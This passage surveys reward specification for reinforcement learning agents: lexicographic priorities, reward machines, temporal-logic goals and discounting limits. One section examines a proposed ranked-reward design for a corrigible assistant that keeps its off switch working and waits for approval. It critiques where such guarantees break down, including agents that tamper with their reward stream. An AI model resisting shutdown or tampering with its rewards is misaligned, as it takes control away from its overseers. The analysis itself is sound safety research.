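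An agent can also keep the rewards separate. In each state, it finds the actions that are best for the top reward and uses the next reward to choose among them. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published a learning algorithm of this kind in 1998. It treats two actions as tied only if their estimated values are exactly equal, which is a problem when the estimates come from noisy experience. Two routes that are equally good for the blood sample might have estimates of 0.9001 and 0.8999, and the agent would then choose between them without considering the post.

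*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) allows some *slack*, a small loss on a higher-priority reward that the agent may accept to do better on a lower-priority one. Wray and colleagues consider a strict order too rigid when accepting a minimal risk would greatly reduce cost. With a slack of 0.002 on the sample, the hospital robot would choose policy B and deliver the post.

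Their preferences can also be conditional, so that the order of the goals changes with the state. They tested their planning algorithm on a semi-autonomous driving problem. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) continues the work on priorities that vary with context.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues give learning agents a tolerance, τ. The agent learns separate Q-values for each reward. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose value on the highest-priority reward is within τ of the best, then applies the same test to the remaining actions with the next reward, and so on. The 1998 algorithm is the special case where τ is 0.

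Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions, one of which is that τ is positive but smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in any state. Read literally, this condition rules out all ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero, and without ties the lower-priority rewards would never affect the choice of action. They presumably mean the smallest non-zero difference. They note that the designer generally can't know the limit in advance.

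They also prove a weaker guarantee, that for a tolerance τ of any size, the total loss on the top reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). The agent can use the tolerance again at every step, so small losses add up. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the total loss could be as much as 0.1, which is a lot if the top reward is 1, given once for delivering the sample.

A second family of their algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the highest-priority reward first, then improves the next one while keeping the first close to the level already reached. Each update still follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm changes the weights as it learns, so the designer doesn't need to know the right weights beforehand.

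Skalse and colleagues tested both families on tasks where safety came first and performance second, with mixed results:

- **Pole balancing.** The cart had to stay inside a safe region. The Q-value method earned the most reward of the methods that learned fairly safe policies.
- **A grid with unsafe squares.** Random slips moved the agent 10% of the time. The Q-value method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-based methods were about as safe as most of their rivals and earned the most.
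- **A busy road junction.** All the methods had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, because the agents made progress on the second goal when the first was too hard. Strict priority requires this if all the policies tie on safety, but the agents may have failed to find the safer ones. Most people would rather a car stayed parked than learned to cross a junction while crashing as often as one that acts at random. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning.

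### A priority order for corrigible agents

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes five ranked rewards for a *corrigible* AI assistant, meaning one that lets people correct it and shut it down. From highest priority to lowest, the rewards are for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task.

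Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum in which each weight, from α₁ to α₅, is smaller than the one before. The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower rewards can't outweigh the higher ones. For side effects and the task, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) × α₅

Here the task reward lies between −B and B, and c_min is a negative number no lower than −1. This is the same rule as D/δ, since the task can gain at most 2B and |c_min| must be no larger than the smallest side-effect penalty that the designer wants to rule out. Suppose B is 1 and |c_min| is 0.1, so that weights of 21 on side effects and 1 on the task meet the condition. A side effect with a penalty of 0.01 then takes only 0.21 points off the assistant's total, so the assistant would accept it for a task gain of 0.3, which it would not do under a true lexicographic order.

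Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects. This proof is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because it concerns only the optimal policies. Nayebi also bounds how often an assistant with imperfectly learned rewards or an imperfect planner would break these rules.

The extension to many rounds can apply only if γ is below 1/9. It requires the safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for side effects, |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than α₄. The sum is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which gives the bound on γ.

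With such a low discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1.3% of its size, so the assistant hardly plans ahead. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights removes this limit on γ. Even when γ is below the limit, the bound on the probability of failure grows very quickly with the number of rounds. For ten rounds at γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the learning and planning errors by a factor that includes 1.1 billion.

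Another of Nayebi's results is that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can, among other things, replace its future rewards with a higher constant. Nayebi presents the five separate rewards as the way around this. But the assistant adds them up and maximises the total, which is a single stream, so the argument seems to apply to it too. An assistant that compared the five rewards in order, as the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues do, would be closer to a lexicographic design, but its designer would have to decide how much loss to tolerate on each safety reward.

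## First one goal, then another

A priority order ranks goals by importance, but many tasks also have an order in time. To bring coffee to the office, a robot must visit the coffee machine first. According to Dean and colleagues, reward functions cannot specify "achieve p, then q" unless the agent can perceive or remember that it has achieved p. For an agent that can, they write the goal as asap(prev(p) and q), where prev(p) means "p has been achieved".

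### One bit of memory

Suppose a coffee machine, a hall and an office stand in a row from west to east. The robot starts in the hall, and every move works. In one run, it goes straight to the office. In another, it goes west to the machine, back to the hall and on to the office. Both runs end in the office, but only the second delivers coffee.

A reward function on squares gives the office the same reward whichever route the robot took to get there. Adding a reward for reaching the machine's square does not help. From the hall, the robot can reach any square in at most one step, so no route, including the coffee run, can earn more than going straight to the square with the highest reward and staying there.

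The remedy is a bit that switches from "no" to "yes" when the robot reaches the machine. Each state is now a square paired with a value of the bit. There are six such pairs, but the robot is never at the machine with the bit at "no", so only five states are possible.

| Square | Been to the machine? | Reward | Best action | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall (start) | no | −1 | west | 3 |
| Office | no | −1 | west | 4 |
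| Machine | yes | −1 | east | 2 |
| Hall | yes | −1 | east | 1 |
| Office | yes | 0, absorbing | any | 0 |

The robot passes through the hall twice, and the best action there is different each time. Without the bit, it could still deliver coffee eventually by moving at random in the hall, but even the best random choice, a fair coin toss, takes 7 steps on average instead of 3.

The formula asap(prev(p) and q) can fail to capture what the designer intended. The bit records only that the robot has been to the machine, so if the robot spills the coffee in the hall, it carries on to the office with an empty cup. A robot that can sense the cup should use "holding coffee" instead.

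The formula also minimises the time to finish the whole task, not the time to reach p. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The robot uses the second, which takes 9 steps in all instead of 12. That is sensible for coffee, but if p were "sound the fire alarm" and q were "leave the building", most people would want the robot to use the nearer alarm.

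### Reward formulas about the past

Finding the right memory bit is easy for one coffee run but harder for a long list of conditions. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave a method that adds the memory automatically. In one of their examples, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps.

The designer specifies each reward as a number paired with a formula in a temporal logic of the past. The operators include "previously" (at the step before), "once" (at some step so far) and "since". The agent receives the number at every step where the formula is true of its history. Because the formulas refer only to the past, they avoid the difficulties of goals over an infinite future.

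The notation forces the designer to decide what "reach G" means. Suppose G holds at steps 3, 4 and 9 of a ten-step run.

| Reward formula | Steps that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| G | 3, 4, 9 |
| Once G | 3 to 10 |
| G, and never G before | 3 |
| G, and not G in the previous three steps | 3, 9 |

The first formula encourages the agent to stay in G, as amap(G) does. The third rewards only the first arrival. A designer can also reward speed by attaching separate rewards to "within one step of the request", "within two" and "within three". A robot that responds in one step receives all three rewards.

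To turn such formulas into an ordinary MDP, the algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now. For example, "Q now, and P two steps ago" is true exactly when Q holds now and "P one step ago" was true at the previous step. The planner therefore also has to track that earlier condition, which it attaches to the states as a label.

If P and Q are the only propositions, there are four original states. Recording whether P held at each of the last two steps would give 16 states, but Bacchus and colleagues need only 12. When Q is false, the agent gets no reward at that step, so it no longer matters whether P held two steps ago.

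The algorithm then starts from each original state with an empty history and generates the labelled states that the agent can reach. Standard planning methods can solve the resulting MDP, and Bacchus and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem. While acting, the agent updates the label from the states it observes.

### How quickly the states multiply

The coffee bit at most doubles the number of states. In general, Bacchus and colleagues show that each original state needs at most 2^L labels, where L is the total length of the reward formulas. Some formulas need exponentially many labels. For "P held n steps ago", the agent has to remember whether P held at each of the last n steps, which takes 1,024 labels for n = 10 and over a million for n = 20.

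Long periods do not always need so many labels. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, suggest rewarding a care robot for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. If each step lasts a minute, the robot needs only about 480 labels to remember how many minutes have passed since the last pill. A formula about whether the patient took a pill exactly 480 minutes ago could need 2^480 labels.

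Thiébaux and colleagues also compare ways of constructing the larger MDP. In one example with four original states, the agent earns a reward when q holds and p held two steps before. A simple translation gives eight states, while a more careful one gives six. The careful method detects that q can never become true once p is true and q is false, so it keeps no history from that point. But this analysis can take time and memory exponential in the length of the formulas.

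Neither translation suits a planner that explores only part of the state space, like the envelope planner of Dean and colleagues, because the careful one does most of its work before planning begins and the simple one produces too many states. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore use a logic that describes future states and includes a symbol, $, meaning "the reward arrives now". For example, "p is false until p and $ hold together" gives a reward the first time p is true.

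The planner updates the formula after each step, so it creates memory only for the states it explores. The resulting MDP is the smallest that can be built without looking beyond those states. Thiébaux and colleagues implemented this method and the earlier ones in a planner called NMRDPP, which they describe as the first reported implementation of any of these methods.

### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed a method, first proposed in 2018, for supplying the memory directly to agents that learn without knowing the transition probabilities. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that changes state when certain events happen and determines the reward at each step.

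Their main example is an office laid out as a grid, where the robot breaks any decoration it steps on. The following machine rewards the robot for delivering coffee without breaking any decorations.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | coffee machine | has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | end | 1 |
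| Has coffee | decoration | end | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and earns no reward. The first two machine states serve the same purpose as the bit in the corridor. The rewards depend on history if the state is only the robot's square, but they are Markov if it also includes the machine state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example run of the task without decorations. The robot starts beside the coffee machine, steps onto it, steps back and goes down two squares to the office, where it gets a reward of 1. If it went straight down from the start, it would finish on the same square but get no reward.

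The reward machine also helps the robot learn faster, because it gives the robot access to the rules that determine the reward. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee and earns 0. It can use the machine to work out that the same move with coffee would have earned 1, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues call imagined cases like the second one counterfactual experiences.

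Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, found that learning becomes much harder if the agent cannot see the machine's state. Their agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in that order, and it failed if it visited any letter out of order. An agent next to C should step onto it only if it has already visited A and B. They trained agents with Q-learning for 1,000 episodes and counted successes over the most recent 50.

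Agents that could see the state of the monitor, the program that tracked progress, learned to succeed every time, while agents that could not see it never learned the task reliably. A third group saw the monitor's state but received no intermediate rewards for progress, and it learned about as fast as the first. The advantage therefore came from seeing the monitor's record of progress, not from the extra rewards.

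An agent may also be able to infer the machine from someone else's behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) tests this in a coffee gridworld where each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. For the basic task, the learner inferred exactly the right machine. In a version where strong coffee earned 2 and weak coffee earned 1, it found the right rewards but made one mistake. When a robot carrying strong coffee stepped on a decoration, the inferred machine treated it as if it now had weak coffee. This does not change the optimal policy, which avoids decorations anyway, but it can give the wrong value to policies that sometimes step on them.

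### Tasks that need counting

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward, and larger machines can express any reward that depends on which of a finite set of regular expressions matches the history. These include some patterns that the past-time logic of Bacchus and colleagues cannot express, such as an even number of steps that all satisfy p. But no finite machine can check whether an agent has taken as many steps left as right if the number of steps is unlimited, because it would need a separate state for every possible count.

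Several extensions add memory for this purpose. *Counting reward automata* have counters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, from which the machine can read only the top item. This is enough for tasks in the class of deterministic context-free languages. Donnelly and colleagues use a software-monitoring language that can store numbers as variables.

In the main test, the letter A showed a number N from 1 to 10. The agent then had to visit B, then C, and finally make N visits to D. The new method learned the task for all ten values, while counting automata learned it only for N up to 3. In that range, counting automata learned faster than the new method when they used counterfactual experiences and more slowly when they didn't.

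The comparison shows a difference in convenience more than in what each machine can express. The counting automata failed above 3 because Donnelly and colleagues defined them only for inputs up to 3. Since N never exceeded 10, an ordinary reward machine with 31 non-final states (one at the start, and ten each for waiting for B, C and D) could also have expressed the task. Donnelly and colleagues kept the number of monitor states finite because tabular Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge otherwise. The practical advantage is that one short rule covers every N, while the designer of a finite machine has to add states as the range grows.

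### Monitors with graded rewards

Another extension replaces true and false with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) scores "eventually p" by the highest value of p so far and "always p" by the lowest, much like the worst-moment scores of Fisac and colleagues. In pole balancing, a pole that leans 6 degrees out of a permitted 12 is balanced to degree 0.5. If it has never leaned further, "always balanced" also scores 0.5. The monitor stores the highest and lowest values in registers. A finite reward machine could not store them exactly, because they can be any number between 0 and 1.

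Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with each environment's own hand-written rewards. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, using a score that the agent never saw. The table shows results for five of the twelve environments.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
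| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Cart Pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one in every environment except Frozen Lake, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The hand-written reward did better than the graded monitor in nine of the twelve environments. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance to the goal can be a poor guide in small grid worlds because it ignores obstacles.

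Their definition of the enlarged MDP is also incomplete, because it includes the monitor's state but not the register values, which the reward depends on. Suppose the pole reaches the same upright position in two runs, but leaned 6 degrees earlier in one of them. "Always balanced" now scores 0.5 in that run and 1 in the other, although the definition treats both as the same state. The rewards therefore depend on history again, as they did for the coffee robot without its bit. Adding the register values to the state would solve this but enlarge the state space.

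### Repairing a sequence that is hard to learn

A reward can describe a sequence of goals correctly and still give the agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that automatically revises tasks with this problem. The tasks consist of stages joined by "then" and "or", and in each stage the agent must reach one region while staying inside another. A finite reward machine can express all of these tasks.

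When an agent often fails at a stage, AutoSpec examines the agent's runs and tries four kinds of change in turn. It can shrink the target or the permitted region, add a waypoint, restrict where the stage begins, or send the agent through another part of the task. In one nine-room test, the goal region included a blocked room that the agent could not escape. AutoSpec reduced the region to the part that successful runs had reached, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%.

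Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run which satisfies the revised task also satisfies the original. A run can satisfy the original task but not the revised one, because a smaller target excludes some runs that the designer would have accepted. The theorem does not guarantee that the revised task is easier, since even an impossible task would meet the theorem's condition.

The largest test had 100 rooms and four stages, two of which offered a choice of intermediate targets. Used with DiRL, a learning method that works through the stages in order of estimated difficulty, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. The overall rate is the product of the stage rates, so 60% corresponds to about 88% per stage if all four are equally hard. In randomly generated versions, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and the average training time rose from about 240 to 390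 seconds.

AutoSpec could not repair the 100-room task when used with LSTS, a method that spreads training over all the stages at once. The agent never completed some of the later stages, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to base a change on.

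## Goals stated in temporal logic for an unknown environment

The designer needs some knowledge of the environment to correctly set some of the numbers in the reward functions so far, such as the discount factor, the penalty for a trap or the weight on the more important goal. But a learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start, and its designer often doesn't either. Can the designer choose one reward function in advance that will make the agent maximise the probability of reaching p, or of keeping p true forever, whatever the transition probabilities are?

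*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a computer program. The environment is the input and the policy is the output, and the same program should work on every input.

### Eventually, always and until

Researchers usually write such goals in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a whole infinite run. Its main operators are:

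- **eventually p**: p holds at some step.
- **always p**: p holds at every step.
- **q until p**: p holds at some step, and q holds at every step before it.

Formulas can combine operators. "Always eventually at the dock" means the robot visits the dock infinitely often, and "eventually always upright" describes swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest probability of making the formula true. Dean and colleagues rejected "eventually" for allowing endless delay and "always" for being unattainable, but the formulas, unlike rewards, contain no numbers to adjust when the environment changes.

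Littman and colleagues give an example of rewards that need such adjustment. One action takes the robot through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other avoids that state, but with probability f the robot slips into a different bad state and never gets out. For the goal "not in a bad state until at the goal", the second action is better whenever f is below 1. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8. If f is 0.1, the agent chooses the second action whenever r is above 0.16. If f is 0.3, it never does, however large r is, because the discounted penalty for staying in a bad state forever is 5r, and a 30% chance of that gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, compared with r for the first action.

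The absorbing states of asap-maint(p, q) solve this problem. If the robot can never leave a bad state in the model, one visit carries the same penalty as a permanent stay, and the second action is better for every f below 1. Remembering whether the robot has ever been in a bad state has the same effect. In other cases, though, no amount of memory helps.

### A slow route that is sure to arrive

Suppose a robot has two ways to reach its dock. The first works immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck for good. The second is through a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.001 at each attempt. The robot can keep trying, so it will eventually get through with probability 1, after 1,000 attempts on average. To maximise the probability of satisfying the formula "eventually at the dock", the robot should therefore choose the door.

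With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the first route is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The door is worth 0.99 × 0.001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.090, so the agent takes the first route. It chooses the door only if γ is above about 0.999, and a door that is harder to open requires a higher γ.

| γ | Gamble | Door opens 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
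| 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 0.999999 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

For any γ below 1, the agent gambles if the door's chance of opening is less than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is slightly below 1 − γ. The step penalty doesn't prevent this, since it ranks policies in the same order as the goal reward.

With the same numbers, the controller can also make the wrong choice for "always p". Suppose one heater fails immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise lasts forever, while another fails with probability 0.001 at each step. The first keeps the greenhouse warm forever with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0. With γ = 0.99, however, their values under alap(p) are −49.5 and −9.0, so the controller picks the second, which is certain to fail eventually.

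These choices may not be mistakes. Few people would want a robot to spend ten million steps at a door, and a robot that breaks down with probability 1 − γ at each step is right to gamble. The example counts against discounting only if the designer means "eventually", however long it takes.

### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a more elaborate reward function doesn't avoid this problem. They consider any computable procedure that turns a formula into a reward function and a discount factor. The procedure may use the states, the actions, the starting state and the propositions true in each state, but not the transition probabilities. It *preserves optimality* if, for every choice of transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximises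 the probability of satisfying the formula.

Alur and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no such procedure exists for "eventually p" if γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The result covers both rewards that depend on the agent's whole history and rewards from a finite reward machine. They add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for "always p".

The proof uses a world with four states, in which the agent makes a single choice between two actions:

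1. Suppose that all the probabilities are 1, that action 1 leads straight to the goal, and that action 2 leads to a waiting room with no exit. The reward must then favour action 1 by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all further rewards add up to no more than ε/2.
3. Now give the waiting room a tiny chance per step of leading to the goal, so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. Also give action 1 a small chance of failing for good.
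4. Action 2 is now certain to reach the goal and action 1 is not. But the first t steps look almost the same as before, so the reward still favours action 1.

The theorem depends on fixing the reward first and then choosing probabilities that make it fail. A designer who knew the probabilities could choose a γ high enough for the reward to work. The theorem also does not cover undiscounted rewards. If γ = 1 and the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching p, its expected total reward equals the probability of reaching p.

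### What an agent can learn from a finite sample

Discounting has a compensating advantage for learning agents. With discounted rewards, some algorithms find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that the designer can calculate without knowing the transition probabilities. This is called a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for "always p", and say that their proof can be adapted to "eventually p".

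Learning is difficult because a tiny change in a probability can completely change the value of a policy. Suppose one heater never fails and another fails once in a million steps. The first satisfies "always warm" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but an agent that tests each for a thousand steps will probably see no difference. Under alap(p) with γ = 0.99, the two heaters have values of 0 and about −0.01, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. The discounting that makes the robot gamble at the door therefore also lets an agent learn from limited experience.

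*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that the formulas an agent can learn with a PAC guarantee are exactly the *finitary* ones, whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. An example is "at the dock within 100 steps". "Eventually at the dock" and "always warm" are not finitary, because a robot might still reach the dock however long it has been away, and the next step might be cold however long it has been warm.

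Their central example can be pictured as a room with two levers. At each pull, one lever has a probability p of sending the robot to its dock, and the other has the same probability of sending it down the stairs. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which lever is which, and until something happens it can only guess. To have a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

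N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no fixed number is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all other non-finitary formulas by building a similar pair of worlds for each.

They also tested existing algorithms for LTL goals with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a nearly optimal policy in 90% of runs. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem is about guarantees that hold in all environments, including very unfavourable ones. Alur and colleagues note that the existing algorithms work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

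The simplest way to get a guarantee is to set a deadline. Yang and colleagues show that learning to satisfy a finitary formula reduces to maximising total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. The designer then has to choose the deadline, and the agent has to keep track of the time.

### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues propose *geometric linear temporal logic* (GLTL), which softens deadlines by making each operator expire with a fixed probability at every step. "Eventually p" then means that p must become true before the operator expires, and "always p" means that p must hold until the operator expires. If the probability of expiry is 0.01 per step, the operator lasts 100 steps on average. Because this probability never changes, the agent doesn't need to track how much time has passed.

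This makes "always p" learnable. Suppose that at each step the operator expires with probability 0.1 and a heater fails with probability q. If the operator has a chance to expire before each possible failure, the heater satisfies the formula with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9q). This probability is 1 for a heater that never fails and 0.991 for one that fails on average once in a thousand steps. A small error in the estimate of q therefore changes it only slightly.

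GLTL also handles the example with the two bad states correctly. The agent fails as soon as it enters a bad state, so the action that passes through one never succeeds. The agent therefore chooses the other action, whatever the chance of slipping.

But random expiry is a form of discounting. If "eventually p" has a probability 1 − γ of expiring at each step, a policy satisfies it with probability E[γ^T], which is the value of the goal reward. At the jammed door, with γ = 0.99, the agent would again compare 0.495 with 0.090 and take the gamble. A GLTL formula means the same thing in every environment, but it is no longer the original "eventually p", and the designer still has to choose how long each operator should last. One advantage over a plain discount is that operators in the same formula can last for different lengths of time.

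### A parameter close enough to 1

Another approach keeps the original formula and uses a reward that is correct only if one of its parameters is close enough to 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) does this for the ω-regular goals, a somewhat larger class that includes all LTL formulas. The method translates the goal into an automaton that follows the run and has some transitions marked as *accepting*. The run satisfies the goal if it contains infinitely many accepting transitions.

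Rewarding every accepting transition would not work, because it would favour policies that make such transitions more often, even if they are less likely to satisfy the goal. In a comparison that Hahn and colleagues use, one policy is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the first policy would average 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, although the first satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

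They therefore add an absorbing state to the model. Each accepting transition sends the agent there with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its probability of reaching it. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually reaches the absorbing state, however rare those transitions are. The two policies above now score 1 and 0.5, as they should.

ζ is not a discount factor, since steps without accepting transitions cost nothing. For "eventually at the dock", accepting transitions begin only once the robot has arrived. The jammed door therefore scores 1 and the gamble 0.5 for any ζ, and the agent chooses the door.

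The method's weakness is that a run can reach the absorbing state through accepting transitions made before it fails. In the simplest automaton for "always warm", every warm step is an accepting transition. With ζ = 0.99, the heater that fails once in a thousand steps reaches the absorbing state with probability 0.91, while the heater that fails immediately half the time does so with probability of about 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the first heater, which is certain to fail eventually. It correctly chooses the second only if ζ is above about 0.999.

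Hahn and colleagues prove that some threshold below 1 is always high enough. It is sufficient that

(1 − ζ) × f < δ

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is now the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer has to guess ζ. If some policy satisfies the goal with certainty, however, any ζ is correct in theory.

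In the experiments, the learned success probabilities matched exact calculations on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states. But the best policy was certain to succeed in 19 of the 21, so these tests provide little evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when success is uncertain. Q-learning could not distinguish the right policy from the wrong one when ζ was too low, even in a case where any ζ is correct in theory.

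Alur and colleagues describe a related method, by Bozkurt and others, that uses only discounted rewards. It applies one discount factor in accepting states and a higher one elsewhere, and it is also correct once the factors are close enough to 1. This doesn't contradict Alur and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because how close the factors must be depends on the transition probabilities.

### Averaging instead of discounting

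An alternative to discounting is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. Alur and colleagues show that this works for the two basic goals without knowing the transition probabilities. For "eventually p", a reward machine gives 0 until p first holds and 1 at every step after that. Each run then averages 0 or 1, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of reaching p. For "always p", the machine gives 1 until p first fails and 0 from then on. In the jammed-door example, the two routes have expected averages of 0.5 and 1.

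As with the formula "eventually p" itself, the agent has no reason to hurry, because any finite delay disappears from an infinite average.

More complicated formulas need memory. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its one visit, the car stays at home forever, so its long-run average reward is the same as that of a car that never leaves home. No Markov reward can separate the two, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A reward machine can separate them by counting visits up to two and giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

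Alur and colleagues had also found that, for "always eventually p", no such machine is correct in every environment if its only input is whether p holds, rather than the state itself. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could be correct. Le and colleagues prove that one can be, for every LTL formula and every ω-regular goal.

The construction is easiest to understand when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The machine tracks progress through the formula and identifies loops that satisfy it and that the agent can stay in forever. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in such a loop, as long as the agent takes the actions the machine has assigned. If the agent deviates, the reward is 0 from then on. Without this rule, an agent that had to keep visiting a certain room could stay in the room next door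 forever and still collect the full reward, because the two rooms belong to the same loop.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition the agent has made and updates its list of loops whenever a new transition occurs. It may reward the wrong behaviour for a while, but only finitely many new transitions can occur, and early mistakes don't affect the long-run average reward. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the highest possible.

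The drawback is the machine's size, which Le and colleagues acknowledge is exponential. A world with six squares and five actions has 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 conceivable transitions, and so up to 2^180 possible records, not counting the memory for the formula. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton for the formula, and Le and colleagues conjecture that this smaller size is the minimum.

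They also show that an agent can learn such goals in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, γ is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the chance of failure is 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² is finite, only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every successful one gives an optimal policy. But there is no bound on how many rounds this takes, which is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues that rules out a guarantee after any fixed number of samples. Research on this approach has continued, for instance in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

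### Knowing something about the environment

The theorems on discounted rewards and PAC guarantees assume that the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, but designers often know something. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Brázdil and others that has a PAC guarantee if the designer can state the smallest non-zero transition probability. In the room with two levers, a robot that knows p is at least 0.001 can pull one lever about 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of finding out what that lever does.

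The same knowledge can help a designer set γ. If each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability at least 0.001, γ = 0.9999 is high enough for the robot to prefer the door to the gamble. A larger building may require a much higher γ. If the robot has to get through two such doors in a row, and any failure sends it back to the first, it needs about a million steps on average, even though no single probability is below 0.001.

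The guarantee for an algorithm by Fu and Topcu depends instead on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Alur and colleagues list an algorithm by Ashok and others among those whose guarantees depend on the smallest non-zero probability. Yang and colleagues describe it as being for goals such as "eventually p". It runs for a set time and then reports a policy with a bound on how far that policy may be from the best one. In an unfavourable environment the bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

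## Sets of acceptable behaviour that no reward function singles out

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can tune the numbers in a reward function to fit them. Even then, some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. Abel and colleagues proved this for finite environments. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. Her task can take three forms:

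- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
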